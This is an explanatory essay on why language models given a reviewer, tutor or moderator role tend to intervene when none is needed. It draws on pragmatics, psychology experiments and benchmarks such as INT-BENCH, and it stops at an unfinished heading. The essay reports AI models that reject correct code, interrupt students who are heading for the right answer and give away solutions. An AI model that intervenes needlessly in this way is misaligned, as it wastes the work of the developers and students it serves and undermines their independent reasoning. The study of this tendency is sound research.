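# Whether language models read a role, tool or rulebook as a call to act

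## What does it mean to read a role as a call to act?

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting what comes next. Developers use such models as code reviewers, tutors, forum moderators and monitors, often by describing the job in a sentence or two. In all of these jobs, the right response is frequently to do nothing. Models often step in anyway, possibly because the job description itself suggests that somebody expects action.

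A developer might write "You are a code reviewer" at the top of a model's instructions, then paste in a short, correct function and a description of what it should do. The model can approve the function or report a fault. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested five models on this kind of task. Their instructions cast each model as a senior software engineer specializing in code review and asked whether the code satisfied the requirement, yes or no. They had a correct version and a buggy version for each of more than 700 programming tasks, and the models often rejected the correct one.

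### What the instructions leave open

A role prompt assigns a model a function, such as reviewer, tutor or moderator. It usually sits in the system prompt, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes as the first message of a conversation, containing instructions that the user neither writes nor sees. Some role prompts only set a manner, as in Lambert's example of a chatbot that talks like a pirate. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, similarly presents a role as a way to focus the model's behavior and tone. "You are a code reviewer" also implies a task, which is to find faults and report them. Taken literally, though, the sentence specifies only the kind of judgment the developer wants.

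A tool description typically gives the tool's name, what it does and the input it takes ("search: looks up current information on the web"). A rulebook, such as a forum's content policy, lists the conduct that counts as a violation. Like a role description, neither text includes the claim that the function, question or forum post in front of the model needs action. For example, a code reviewer could do the job perfectly and approve every function for a week, if none of them needed changes.

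### Counting the outcomes

An intervention is any act the role makes available, such as a comment, a correction, a fault report, a replacement or a tool call. Inaction means leaving things as they are, whether by waiting, approving, reporting nothing or calling no tool. The numbers below are invented. Suppose a reviewer model sees 100 functions, 20 of which are faulty.

| | Function is faulty (20) | Function is correct (80) |
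|---|---|---|
| Model reports a fault (42) | 18 hits | 24 false alarms |
| Model approves (58) | 2 misses | 56 correct approvals |

A false alarm is an intervention on a case that needed none, and a miss is inaction on a case that needed intervention. Over-intervention is a pattern of false alarms. (Jin and Chen count "correct code" as the positive answer, so their paper calls a rejected correct function a "false negative". Here it is a false alarm.) The false-alarm rate in the table, which measures how often the model flags correct code, is 24 out of 80, or 30%. A developer reading the model's reports would instead see that 24 out of 42, or 57%, were needless.

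The base rate is the share of cases that need intervention, here 20%, and it doesn't depend on the reviewer. Suppose the same model reviews another 100 functions, 60 of them faulty, and still catches 90% of the faults and wrongly rejects 30% of the correct functions. It reports 54 real faults and 12 false alarms. Its intervention rate has risen from 42% to 66%, although its false alarms have halved. A high intervention rate therefore proves nothing by itself, since many of the cases may have needed intervention.

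In *AI Assistants Overassist*, for example, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a "teacher" model watch a "student" model's reasoning unfold 50 characters at a time and choose at each step whether to wait or intervene. The teachers intervened in 90% of episodes. Judging that figure requires knowing how often the student fails without help, which was on 57% of the problems. Even if the teachers intervened in every one of those failures, about 33 of every 100 episodes would still be interventions on a student who was heading for the right answer. Teo and colleagues therefore calculate a separate intervention rate for the problems that the student would have solved unaided.

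Accuracy, the share of all cases judged correctly, can also mislead. The reviewer in the table is right in 74 cases out of 100, but a reviewer that approved everything without reading it would be right in 80. *GeoContext* (2026), which tests whether models confirm false claims about where a photograph was taken, rejects raw accuracy because a model that always answers no is right on every false claim. The opposite error is to count only restraint. In *Omni-Life* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that follow live video and must choose when to speak, a model called Gander stayed appropriately silent 99% of the time but caught only about 1% of the events that called for a response. *Code Review is a Conversation* (2026) calls the corresponding failures in review assistants over-commenting and under-intervening.

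A test of over-intervention must include cases where inaction is known to be right and cases where it is known to be wrong. For some jobs, nobody can supply such cases. In *To Facilitate or not to Facilitate* (Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos, 2026), ten human experts and six models read six-comment excerpts from discussions and judged whether a facilitator should step in. The models favoured stepping in far more often than the experts did. The study deliberately set no correct answer, because experienced facilitators disagree among themselves, so it could show that the models and experts differed but not which of them were right.

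### Ability and readiness

The threshold is how probable a problem must seem before the model intervenes. A low threshold can be sensible even if it causes false alarms. If a missed bug does four times as much harm as a needless report, the least harmful policy on average is to report whenever the chance of a bug exceeds one in five, which will produce many false alarms.

Others come from an inability to tell good code from bad. A reviewer that tossed a coin would reject 40 of the 80 correct functions, without leaning toward intervention at all. Signal detection theory, which radar engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, separates ability from readiness. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply it to the question of when a model should act. Write H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate, and z for the function that converts a rate into a distance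 on the standard bell curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the model tells the two kinds of case apart. The criterion (c) measures how reluctant it is to act, and a negative value means that it acts readily. The reviewer in the table has an H of 0.9 and an F of 0.3, which give a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about −0.38. A reviewer with an H of 0.7 and an F of 0.1 is equally sensitive but more reluctant to act, with the same d′ and a c of about +0.38. On the same 100 functions, it would raise 8 false alarms instead of 24 and miss 6 faults instead of 2.

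Real models differ in this way. On When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether a model should call a tool, Dong and colleagues found that gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost identical balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on cases that need the tool and cases that don't), at 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even where it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. These errors need different fixes, but the accuracy figures alone don't show that.

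### An inference about the case and an inference about the request

A role can push a model toward intervention in two ways. Suppose the reviewer meets a correct function with an unusual loop, and such loops are twice as common in faulty functions as in correct ones. With a 20% base rate of faults, the loop raises the odds of a fault from 1:4 to 1:2, a probability of 33%. If the threshold is 50%, the model approves the function.

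In an inference about the case, the model treats being assigned the role as evidence that this case contains a problem. It would reason that people ask for a review when they suspect something, so this function is probably suspect. If that raises the starting probability of a fault from 20% to 50%, the loop brings it to 67%, and the model reports a fault. Between colleagues this inference is often sound, since a person who asks for a second look may well have a reason. It fails in an automated pipeline that sends every function to review, because the request is then no evidence about any particular function.

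When the model makes an inference about the request, it takes the assignment as evidence that the speaker wants the role exercised. It may reason that the function is probably fine, but that a developer who sets up a reviewer wants comments and would see an empty review as unfinished work. The probability stays at 33%, but the threshold drops to, say, 25%, so the model reports the loop. It might also report a missing input check that the requirement never mentioned. Requests often do imply more than they state. Anthropic warns developers that a Claude model asked "can you suggest some changes" will sometimes only suggest them when the user may have wanted them made. In that case, the model reads the request too literally and does too little.

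The two inferences look the same in a table of outcomes because a raised probability and a lowered threshold both shift the criterion c, producing more hits and more false alarms at an unchanged d′. In principle, one could separate them by asking the model how likely a fault is. It would answer 67% under the inference about the case and 33% under the inference about the request. They also need different corrections. Telling the model that most functions in the pile are correct addresses the inference about the case, and telling it that an empty review is welcome addresses the inference about the request.

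*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested how six openly available models use a stated base rate when judging whether German texts came from a person or an AI. When the prompt changes that rate, an ideal judge shifts its odds by the same factor as the base-rate odds. Going from 20% to 50%, for example, multiplies the odds by four. Before the training that makes a model into an assistant, the models shifted by less than the ideal factor, and afterwards most of them shifted by more. If a role prompt acts as a hint about the base rate, assistants may well overreact to it. But Laubrock's prompts stated the rate outright, so the results don't show whether a model infers one from a job title.

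### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that a role, tool or rulebook makes a model more likely to intervene because the model draws one or both of these inferences from having received it. Linguists call this a conversational implicature, which is something a listener infers from a cooperative speaker's choice to say something, beyond its literal meaning. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) describes such inferences as a routine part of everyday conversation, and the theory goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. Here, saying that a model "infers" something means that its output changes as it would if a listener had drawn the inference, and implies nothing about experience or deliberation.

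Models respond to requests because of instruction tuning, a stage of training on instructions paired with suitable responses. In Lambert's example, a model without this training may follow the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals, while an instruction-tuned model answers that it is Paris.

A high false-alarm rate under a reviewer prompt would show that a model over-intervenes, but not that the role is the cause, since the model might reject just as much correct code without a role prompt. The answer format could also produce the same effect. Dong and colleagues reworded their questions so that "No" meant "act", and found that 4 of 16 models had a marked preference for the word "No" whatever the question. In Jin and Chen's experiment, "No" is the answer that reports a fault, so a model with that preference would reject correct code without having inferred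 anything from its role. The two papers tested different models, so this is only a possible explanation that still needs to be ruled out.

A general eagerness to act can't support the hypothesis either. In their main test, Dong and colleagues described a physical situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and asked whether using the tool was wise. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could measure well, 18 said yes less often than the situation warranted. No one had given these models a role, so roles could still make models readier to act. But the role, or something that comes with it, would have to overcome a reluctance that many models start with.

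Direct evidence about the explanation is harder to get. *OverAct* (2026) studied agents (models that carry out tasks by calling tools) that used more tools than the request called for. Having an agent restate the user's intent before acting did not reduce the excess and sometimes slightly increased it. *OverAct* interprets this as a sign that the problem goes beyond a surface misunderstanding of what the user wants. The result counts against the simplest pragmatic account, in which the model misreads the request and would behave better if it reread it. It is weaker evidence against the hypothesis as stated here, because an agent that has inferred that the user wants action can include that inference in its restatement.

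## Why would a listener take being given a role, tool or rule as a sign that it should be used?

People usually assume that what others tell them or hand them is relevant to the task they share. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, built his account of implied meaning on this assumption. It is enough for a listener who is given a rulebook to infer that they should apply it to the task. Concluding that something breaks a rule requires a further inference, which is often wrong.

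### From "here is a rulebook" to "apply it here"

Grice's cooperative principle is that each speaker should contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He sorted more specific expectations, called maxims, into four categories. Speakers should give enough information but not too much (Quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation) and be clear (Manner). Grice conceded that the short wording of the maxim of relation, "Be relevant", hid problems he had not yet solved.

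In one of Paul Grice's examples, a driver beside a stranded car tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and she answers that there is a garage round the corner. She has literally said only where the garage is, but her answer would be irrelevant if she knew it was closed. So he can conclude that she thinks it is open, or at least that it may be.

Grice regarded talking as one kind of cooperative activity, and he thought people bring similar expectations to physical help. Someone who is mending a car and needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Someone mixing the ingredients of a cake does not expect an oven cloth, although it might be welcome later. A cook who was handed one anyway would look for a reason. Perhaps the helper thinks something is already hot, or is only getting things ready. A model could likewise take a tool description in its instructions as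 a sign that the tool is needed now, or only as preparation in case it is needed later.

Grice also gave a general pattern for working out what a speaker implies. Suppose a forum's owner gives a new human moderator the content policy and then a post, without further comment. Following Grice's pattern, the moderator could reason like this:

1. The owner has given me a list of rules and a post.
2. I have no reason to think that the owner is being uncooperative, so the rules should serve some purpose here.
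3. They serve a purpose only if the owner thinks that they bear on this post.
4. The owner can expect me to see this, and has done nothing to stop me from thinking it.
5. So the owner means me to apply the rules to this post.

That conclusion is only about checking, so a moderator who reads the post against every rule and finds no breach has done everything step 5 requires. To conclude that the post breaks a rule, which is the inference about the case, the moderator would also need to believe that owners hand over rules only when they suspect a violation. A moderator who believes that finding nothing would disappoint the owner is making the inference about the request, and may go looking for something to remove. Neither belief follows from Grice's reasoning. He held that when a listener can explain a remark in several ways, as is often the case, the speaker implies the whole open-ended set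 of explanations rather than any single one.

Unneeded extras could strengthen the suspicion. Grice noted that listeners given more information than they need may mistakenly look for a particular point in the excess. If the owner asks only whether a post is polite but also pastes in forty rules about spam and copyright, the moderator may well wonder what problem the owner has noticed.

This explanation faces an obvious objection when the rules are standing instructions. The owner of an automated forum writes the policy once, before most of the posts exist, so the policy can't be a comment on any of them. A human moderator who knows this would infer nothing about today's post from having the policy, but might still infer that the owner wants to see rules enforced. A language model, however, receives the policy and the post together as one stretch of text, and might treat them as though somebody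 had just handed over both. Experiments would have to show whether models draw implicatures of this kind. Grice's theory would also need extending to cover instructions. He stated his maxims for conversations that exchange information, and said that the scheme would have to become more general to cover attempts to direct what other people do.

### Why a deliberate signal counts for more

In *Relevance* (1996), the psychologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson kept Grice's idea that speech raises expectations of relevance, but dropped his maxims and the assumption of cooperation. They argue that anyone who communicates asks for another person's attention, and so implies that the information is worth attending to. This applies to liars as well as to helpful colleagues, since a liar also needs the audience to listen.

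In *Relevance Theory*, Wilson and Sperber (2004) define information as more relevant to a person the more worthwhile conclusions it yields and the less effort it takes to process. Under their presumption of optimal relevance, the audience may presume that a deliberate signal is worth the effort of processing and is the most relevant one the communicator was able and willing to give.

In their example, if you happen to notice that a guest's glass is empty, you may conclude that the guest might like a drink. If the guest waves the empty glass at you, you can usually draw the stronger conclusion that the guest would like one, because the display is deliberate. A content policy on a forum's help page is like the glass you happen to notice, and a policy that the owner sends along with a post is more like the glass the guest waves.

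A long rulebook takes more effort to read than a short one, so a reader who presumes that the effort is worthwhile may expect to get more from it. If so, adding rules could make a moderator more willing to act even when none of the new rules applies. Both consequences seem to follow from Wilson and Sperber's account, although they discuss neither.

Wilson and Sperber also argue that listeners try out interpretations in the order they come to mind and settle on the first one that is relevant enough. On hearing "You are a code reviewer", a listener probably thinks first of a person writing comments on code. A listener who stops there doesn't consider the less typical case of a reviewer who reads carefully and writes nothing.

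In relevance theory, as in Grice's theory, giving a moderator rules can make sense even if the post breaks none of them. The moderator needs both the post and the rules to conclude that the post breaks no rule. Wilson and Sperber call this kind of conclusion a contextual implication and count it as the most important type of worthwhile result. It can therefore justify the effort of reading the rules, as long as the moderator regards it as worth having.

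### Cancelling the implication

A speaker can take back a conversational implicature without contradicting herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes a speaker whose wording hints at some doubt about whether she sees something red. She can add that she doesn't mean to imply any doubt, and what she said remains true. Grice called this explicit cancellation. Context can also cancel an implicature, as when the moderator learns that the software attaches the policy to every post automatically.

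When the owner says "Here are our rules. Most posts need no action," the second sentence explicitly cancels the suggestion that the owner expects a violation. It contradicts nothing in the rules, and the moderator is still instructed to check each post, as the owner wants. But the moderator no longer needs to suppose that something is wrong with the post to make sense of being given the rules, because the owner has described a job in which checking usually leads to no action.

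Another of Grice's criteria can be used to test whether an effect comes from an implicature. An implicature depends mainly on what the speaker said and not on the exact words, so a paraphrase should normally carry it too. "You are a code reviewer" and "Your job is to review code" should therefore encourage intervention about equally. If a model intervened much more often after one than the other, the difference would have to come from the particular words. An exception is odd or long-winded wording, since a listener may look for a reason the speaker chose it.

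### How much should an assignment change a listener's mind?

Bayes' rule gives the proper size of the inference about the case:

posterior odds of a problem = prior odds × P(role assigned | problem) / P(role assigned | no problem).

The prior odds describe how likely a problem was before anyone assigned the role. The fraction is how often people assign the role when there is a problem, divided by how often they assign it when there isn't. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

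Suppose 10% of the functions a team writes are faulty, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. The team calls a reviewer for every faulty function and for one in five sound ones. The fraction is then 1 divided by 0.2, or 5, so the posterior odds that a function under review is faulty are 5 to 9, a probability of about 36%. Counting gives the same answer. Out of 100 functions, the reviewer sees all 10 faulty ones and 18 of the 90 sound ones, so 10 of the 28 under review are faulty.

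If the team sends every function to review, the fraction is 1 and the probability stays at 10%. The fraction doesn't depend on how often the team asks for reviews overall. A team that sends half of its faulty functions and a tenth of its sound ones to review also has a fraction of 5, so the probability is again 36%.

A reviewer often doesn't know how the team selects functions. Suppose the reviewer thinks it equally likely that the team sends every function and that it sends only one in five sound functions. The chance that a sound function reaches review then averages 0.6, so the fraction falls to about 1.7 and the probability to about 16%. An uncertain listener should therefore be slightly suspicious, but much less so than one who knows that the team selects.

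"Most cases need nothing" is ambiguous. It could mean that 90% of all the functions the team writes are correct, in which case a reviewer who believes the team selects which ones to send would still put the probability of a fault at 36%. If it means that 90% of the functions the reviewer will see are correct, the figure already accounts for the selection, and the probability is 10%. "Most" is also a weak word, since it would still be true at 36%. "About nine in ten of the functions you see will be correct" would cancel the implication more reliably, at least for a listener who uses stated rates well.

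### When does a suspicion justify acting?

The threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability of a problem, A the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Reporting a fault costs (1 − p) × A on average, because it does harm only when the function is sound. Staying silent costs p × M. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

p > A / (A + M).

If missing a fault is twice as bad as raising a false alarm, a reviewer should report a fault when its probability is above one in three. Suppose two reviewers agree on this and differ only in what they infer from being given the assignment. The one who puts the probability of a fault at 10% before reading the code should approve the function unless something in the code counts against it. The one who puts it at 36% should report a fault unless the code lowers that probability.

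The inference about the request needs one more term. Suppose the reviewer believes that an empty review would disappoint the developer, whether or not the code is sound, and let S be the cost of that disappointment. Silence now costs p × M + S, and the threshold becomes

p > (A − S) / (A + M).

With A at 1, M at 2 and S at 0.5, the threshold drops from 33% to about 17%, and it reaches zero once S is as large as A. A reviewer who thinks an empty review is at least as bad as a false report has no reason to approve code without comment, however good it looks.

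Even a modest S can matter. The unusual loop from the earlier example doubles the odds of a fault, which would raise a 10% starting probability to 18%, just enough to cross the lowered threshold.

Each kind of wording should change a particular part of this calculation.

| Wording in the role prompt | What it should change |
|---|---|
| "About one in ten of the functions you see is faulty" | The starting probability, with any selection already included |
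| "Every function goes through this review" | The fraction in Bayes' rule, which becomes 1 |
| "A needless report costs an engineer a morning" | A, which raises the threshold |
| "A missed fault can take the service down" | M, which lowers the threshold |
| "An empty review is a complete review" | S, which falls to zero |
| "Comment only when necessary" | No single term |

The instruction "Comment only when necessary" doesn't specify how often comments are needed or how harmful an unnecessary one would be. A reviewer will think a comment is necessary if they already believe the function is probably faulty, or if they think the developer needs to see some comments.

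### What people infer from a laboratory

Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, described a human version of this problem. In an informal comparison, an experimenter asked acquaintances for a favor and, when they agreed, told them to do five push-ups. They tended to ask "Why?" Similar people who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment were given the same instruction, and they typically asked "Where?"

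Orne's group then looked for a task so pointless that people would stop doing it. They gave each participant about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, took away the participant's watch and said that the experimenter would return eventually. After five and a half hours the experimenter gave up. In another version, participants finished a sheet and then picked up a card, always the same, with instructions to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next one. People still tended to carry on for several hours, and afterwards they explained the task as an endurance test or something like it.

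Orne described this work as highly informal, with three or four people in each group. It is also limited as evidence about roles, because the experimenter had explicitly told participants to keep working, and they inferred only the purpose. When the instruction made no sense to them, they assumed that the experimenter was being reasonable and supplied a point for it, much as Grice's driver did with the remark about the garage.

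Orne used "demand characteristics" to mean all the cues that let participants infer what an experimenter hopes to find. The procedure itself can be one of them. Orne wrote that when an experimenter gives the same test before and after some treatment, even the dullest student realizes that the experimenter expects a change.

Orne and Scheibe (1964), in *The contribution of nondeprivation factors in the production of sensory deprivation effects*, later tested what such cues can do. They left 20 male students alone for four hours, one at a time, in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. The students could hear cars and birdsong outside. Earlier researchers had reported that people deprived of sights and sounds became confused and performed worse on mental tests, but these students were deprived of very little.

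For ten of the students, the experimenter wore a white coat, asked about fainting spells and kept a tray labeled "Emergency Tray" in view. Their room had a red button marked "Emergency Alarm". For the other ten, he wore ordinary clothes and told them they were a control group and could knock on the window to leave. Orne reported that the first group showed more of the supposed effects of deprivation on 13 of the 14 measures, as predicted. Six of the differences were significant at the 10% level, while chance alone would produce one or two.

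The red button is the closest example in this literature of a tool that nobody needs. Orne and Scheibe called such buttons "eloquent" instructions, because a person who sees one comes to expect that something intolerable may happen. That expectation is an inference about the situation, and one of their participants made a similar inference from the observation window and microphone, asking why anyone was looking and listening "if you didn't expect to see or hear something unusual".

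The button's effect can't be separated from the effects of the coat, the tray and the medical questions, because they all changed together. The experimenter also told the control group that they were controls, which was close to a cancellation. Nobody knows how students with neither the cues nor the explanation would have behaved. The differences were in test performance, so they are evidence that the cues changed what people experienced or expected, but not that having a button makes people press it.

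Orne suspected that cues have the most effect when they convey the experimenter's purpose without making it obvious. He thought that when participants become fully aware of what the experimenter wants, some try so hard to be honest that they push the result in the opposite direction.

Orne also proposed a way to measure what people infer from an experiment's set-up. The researcher describes the procedure to people who won't take part, shows them the materials, and asks what they think the experiment is about. Because they haven't done the task, they can't infer its purpose from their own behavior. Researchers could test a role prompt the same way, by showing it to readers or models without giving them a case to judge, and asking what its author seems to expect. Orne warned that such questioning has demand characteristics of its own.

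### Questionnaires and irrelevant information

Survey researchers have found the same kind of inference in people's answers. In an invented example, two versions of a questionnaire ask how often people get headaches. One offers answers from "less than once a year" to "more than once a month", and the other from "once a week" to "several times a day". A respondent could reasonably take the list as a guide to what is normal, or to how bad a headache must be to count. In *What Respondents Learn from Questionnaires*, Schwarz (1993) reviewed research on how people use response options and the context of a question in this way. He concluded that many apparent "artifacts" of survey design come from respondents making systematic and thoughtful use of what the researcher gave them.

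Schwarz (2004), in *Errors of judgment and the logic of conversation*, extended the argument to experiments on human error. Experimenters routinely present irrelevant information as if it were relevant, and participants who use it look irrational. Schwarz argued that psychologists have therefore overestimated how common such errors are outside the laboratory.

The same criticism could apply to tests of language models. A researcher who gives a model a rulebook and then a post to which no rule applies has broken the maxim of relation, so some of the false alarms may reflect a reasonable guess that the rules were meant to apply. This excuse is weaker in deployment, because most posts an automated moderator receives break no rule.

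### Trading because there is nothing else to do

Economists have asked whether people sometimes act in an experiment mainly because they have nothing else to do. In laboratory asset markets, participants often push prices far above what the asset will pay out, and the price later crashes. A common explanation was speculation, in which people overpay because they hope to resell at a higher price. Lei, Noussair and Plott (2001), in *Nonspeculative bubbles in experimental asset markets*, made speculation impossible and found that bubbles and crashes still occurred. They attributed much of the trading that accompanies bubbles to participants having no other activity available.

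An experimenter can test this by giving participants a second market to occupy them. In a later replication, trading in the original asset fell significantly when the second market was open, but large price bubbles persisted.

*Nonspeculative bubbles revisited* confirmed that bubbles form in the 2001 design but disputed the cause. For example, participants started with very unequal holdings, and the ratio of cash to assets rose with every trade. Both may have pushed prices up. This criticism is about how high prices rose, so it does little to weaken the link between trading and having nothing else to do.

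The harder problem for the pragmatic hypothesis is that participants in the market experiments may have traded because they thought the experimenter wanted to see trades, or because they were bored. A second market would reduce trading in the first either way, by giving participants another way to be useful or to pass the time, so the experiments can't separate the two explanations. Only the first explanation has a clear counterpart in a language model.

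### Giving, taking and the list of options

The dictator game provides a cleaner test, because an experimenter can change the available actions and keep everything else the same. One person, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much of it, if any, to give to a recipient who has no say. Many dictators give something, which economists had often interpreted as evidence of generosity.

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, collected decisions from nearly 200 dictators and varied which actions were available and where the money came from. When dictators could also take money from the other person, far fewer gave anything, although not all dictators chose the most selfish option. Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, likewise found that a chance to take the partner's money could reverse people's generosity.

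Bardsley offered two explanations. One is that participants who can only give or keep might conclude that the study is about giving and behave accordingly, which would make their giving an artifact of the experiment. The other is that people may really value an option differently depending on what else is available, so that keeping everything seems mean when the alternative is to give and fairly decent when it is to steal. Only the first explanation involves an inference about what the experimenter wants.

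Other economists have suggested that dictators treat an option to take as evidence of who owns the money. If the rules let them take their partner's share, they may conclude that they are entitled to it. They would still be inferring something from the list of options, but about the situation rather than the experimenter's wishes.

There is also evidence that whether an act is giving or taking matters in itself. When dictators had to take more to reach the same final split, they tended to leave their partners with more, which suggests that people dislike taking more than they enjoy giving. In preliminary results from a version where recipients chose whether to enter the game, the option to take hardly reduced giving. But dictators may treat recipients who enter voluntarily differently, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right.

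The strongest evidence that giving in dictator games is an artifact of the experiment comes from people who didn't know they were in one. The post *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes a study in which participants could give gambling chips to a stranger who was secretly working with the researchers. None of the 60 people in the two versions that weren't announced as an experiment gave any. The post cautions against relying too heavily on one study of one population. People who know they are in an experiment may also give for reasons other than a guess about its purpose, such as wanting to look generous in front of a researcher.

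In the standard dictator game, people gave money away even though the rules allowed them to keep it all. Many stopped giving when the experimenter added an action that they mostly had no need to use. If the artifact explanation is right, being allowed to do nothing influenced these people less than what they inferred from the other options about the purpose of the exercise.

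## How often do models step in when asked to watch and help only if needed?

INT-BENCH, a tutoring benchmark built by Teo and colleagues, measures how often language models stay silent while watching a student work. Most of the models tested stepped in on nearly every problem. When the same models had advance information that the student's answer was right, they almost never stepped in.

### The wait-or-intervene game

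In each episode, a student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first works through a problem alone and writes out its reasoning. A teacher model, which also has a reference solution, then reads that reasoning in 50-character pieces and decides after each piece whether to intervene, answering Yes or No. If it answers Yes, it writes one message to the student and takes no further part. The experimenters cut off the original reasoning at that point and insert the message, and the student continues from there to a new answer.

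Teo and colleagues used 500 code-debugging problems, 500 mathematics problems and 500 brain teasers. The student solved 45% of the debugging problems, 70% of the mathematics problems and 14% of the brain teasers without help. The teachers were GPT-5.2, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each teacher went through every problem three times, for a total of 18,000 episodes.

The instructions described the teacher as an expert whose goal was to teach the student to solve problems "effectively and efficiently", and added that the teacher could choose not to intervene. The instructions in the main experiment didn't include a request for restraint.

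### How often and how early the teachers stepped in

On average, the teachers stepped in after reading 18% of the reasoning. Their overall intervention rate was 90%. The table shows each teacher's rate on only the problems that the student would have solved unaided.

| Teacher | Debugging | Mathematics | Brain teasers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 95% | 100% |
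| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96% | 74% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74% | 13% | 26% |

Weighting these rates by the student's scores gives an overall false-alarm rate of about 78%. Roughly 38% of all interventions went to a student who was heading for the right answer.

On debugging problems and brain teasers, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B usually intervened after one piece of text. One brain teaser lists words that change gradually from BEETROOT to YOURSELF, and the answer is "be true to yourself". The student had only begun to describe the list when GPT-5.2 told it to read the first and last words aloud and explained what BEETROOT sounds like. The student hadn't yet made a mistake, and the message gave away most of the solution.

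Repeatedly asking a model whether to intervene could produce a high intervention rate by itself. A typical debugging attempt ran to about 1,300 characters, or 26 pieces. A teacher with only a 5% chance of intervening at each piece would intervene in about 74% of such episodes. This can't explain GPT-5.2's rate, because the model hardly ever reached the second piece. When Teo and colleagues sent it 300 characters or a whole sentence at a time, it still intervened in every debugging episode, right after the first piece. It did the same when another copy of GPT-5.2 played the student.

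Gemini did much better as the teacher in mathematics. Its overall rates imply that it intervened on about 94% of the attempts that would have failed and 13% of those that would have succeeded. So, at least in mathematics, partial reasoning contains enough information to tell many of the good attempts from the bad. Gemini had much more trouble telling them apart in debugging, where it intervened on about 90% of the failures and 74% of the successes.

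A teacher that can't tell right attempts from wrong ones may still have good reason to step in. The student failed 86% of the brain teasers. By the threshold formula from the previous section, a teacher that knew only that figure should intervene unless a needless intervention did about six times as much harm as a missed one. In mathematics, the student failed 30% of the time, so intervening on everything makes sense only if a missed intervention does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a needless one. Even then, the teacher has a reason to wait, because it can send only one message and the game has no penalty for reading further. The early interventions in mathematics are therefore harder to defend than those on brain teasers.

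### Teachers who know the outcome

Teo and colleagues reran all the problems in an "Oracle" condition, where the teacher saw the student's complete reasoning, the final answer and whether it was correct. The teacher then decided whether to intervene and, if so, at what point in the reasoning its message should have come.

The intervention rate fell from 90% to 54%, and the average message came 56% of the way through. The teachers intervened on less than 3% of the problems the student had solved, and the highest such rate for any model in any subject was 7%, for DeepSeek on debugging. The teachers intervened on more than 90% of the failures, so their decisions followed the verdict closely.

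This result rules out the strongest version of the inference about the request, in which a model given the role of teacher will find something to teach whatever the student does. In the formula from the previous section, S is the penalty for disappointing the person who set up the role, and A is the penalty for a false alarm. A teacher who knows that the student is right gains nothing by intervening except avoiding S, so it would intervene only if S were larger than A. For these models, S evidently wasn't larger than A.

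A smaller S is still possible, since it would lower the threshold for stepping in only for a teacher who is uncertain. The results also fit a model that takes the role of teacher as a sign that the student is struggling, because it would drop that belief on seeing the verdict. Ordinary uncertainty fits too, since the instructions mentioned no downside to interrupting. Besides informing the teachers, a line stating that the answer is correct could have suggested that the work was finished and needed no comment.

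### Adding "only intervene if truly necessary"

Teo and colleagues also tested two variants of the teacher's instructions, using GPT-5.2 on debugging problems. One included the sentence "Only intervene if truly necessary." The other told the teacher that its goal was to help the student reason independently, and that it should intervene only when absolutely necessary.

| Instructions to GPT-5.2 | Watching piece by piece | Knowing the outcome |
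|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 53% |
| "Only intervene if truly necessary" | 100% | 49% |
| Help the student reason independently | 100% | 51% |

Neither variant delayed the interventions, which still came after about 50 characters. The test covers only one model in one subject area, and that model was among those that intervened most readily. If its tendency to intervene was far above the threshold for answering Yes, restraint wording could have weakened that tendency without changing any answers. A test on Gemini, which had more moderate intervention rates, would have been more likely to reveal an effect.

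As printed in the paper's appendix, these variants also leave out the job title "expert teacher". They begin by telling the model that it is "watching a user attempt a code debugging problem". GPT-5.2 still intervened every time, so if its instructions implied that it should help, the title wasn't essential to that implication. The model was still given a reference solution and asked whether to intervene, and either could suggest that somebody expected help.

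### People in the same position

Teo and colleagues recruited 50 people online to do the teacher's job on 30 of the brain teasers. Each person worked through six attempts by the same student model and could see the solution. Half the participants revealed the reasoning 50 characters at a time, and the other half read all of it before deciding whether to intervene. About half had no teaching experience, but experience made no reliable difference to how often people intervened in this small sample.

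| Interventions on the 30 brain teasers | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Watching piece by piece, all puzzles | 74% | 94% |
| Watching piece by piece, puzzles the student solved | 37% | 72% |
| Knowing the outcome, all puzzles | 79% | 71% |
| Knowing the outcome, puzzles the student solved | 40% | 0% |

Among those who watched piece by piece, people waited on average until 74% of the way through to step in, and the models until 24%. But judging by the published counts, people stayed silent on about one in six of the attempts that were going to fail, while the models missed almost none.

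With full information, the comparison reversed and people intervened more often than the models. Of their 12 interventions on puzzles the student had solved, four praised or confirmed the answer, and others pointed out a flawed step that hadn't affected the result. A teacher could reasonably do either, so counting every intervention on a correct answer as needless somewhat overstates how often people, and perhaps models, step in unnecessarily.

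The models, however, never sent a message that only confirmed the student's reasoning. When watching piece by piece, they revealed the full solution in 14% of their messages, compared with 5% for people, and more often took the student most of the way to it. People made only about 30 decisions in each condition on the six solved puzzles, so the human rates for those puzzles are rough.

### What the interventions did to the answers

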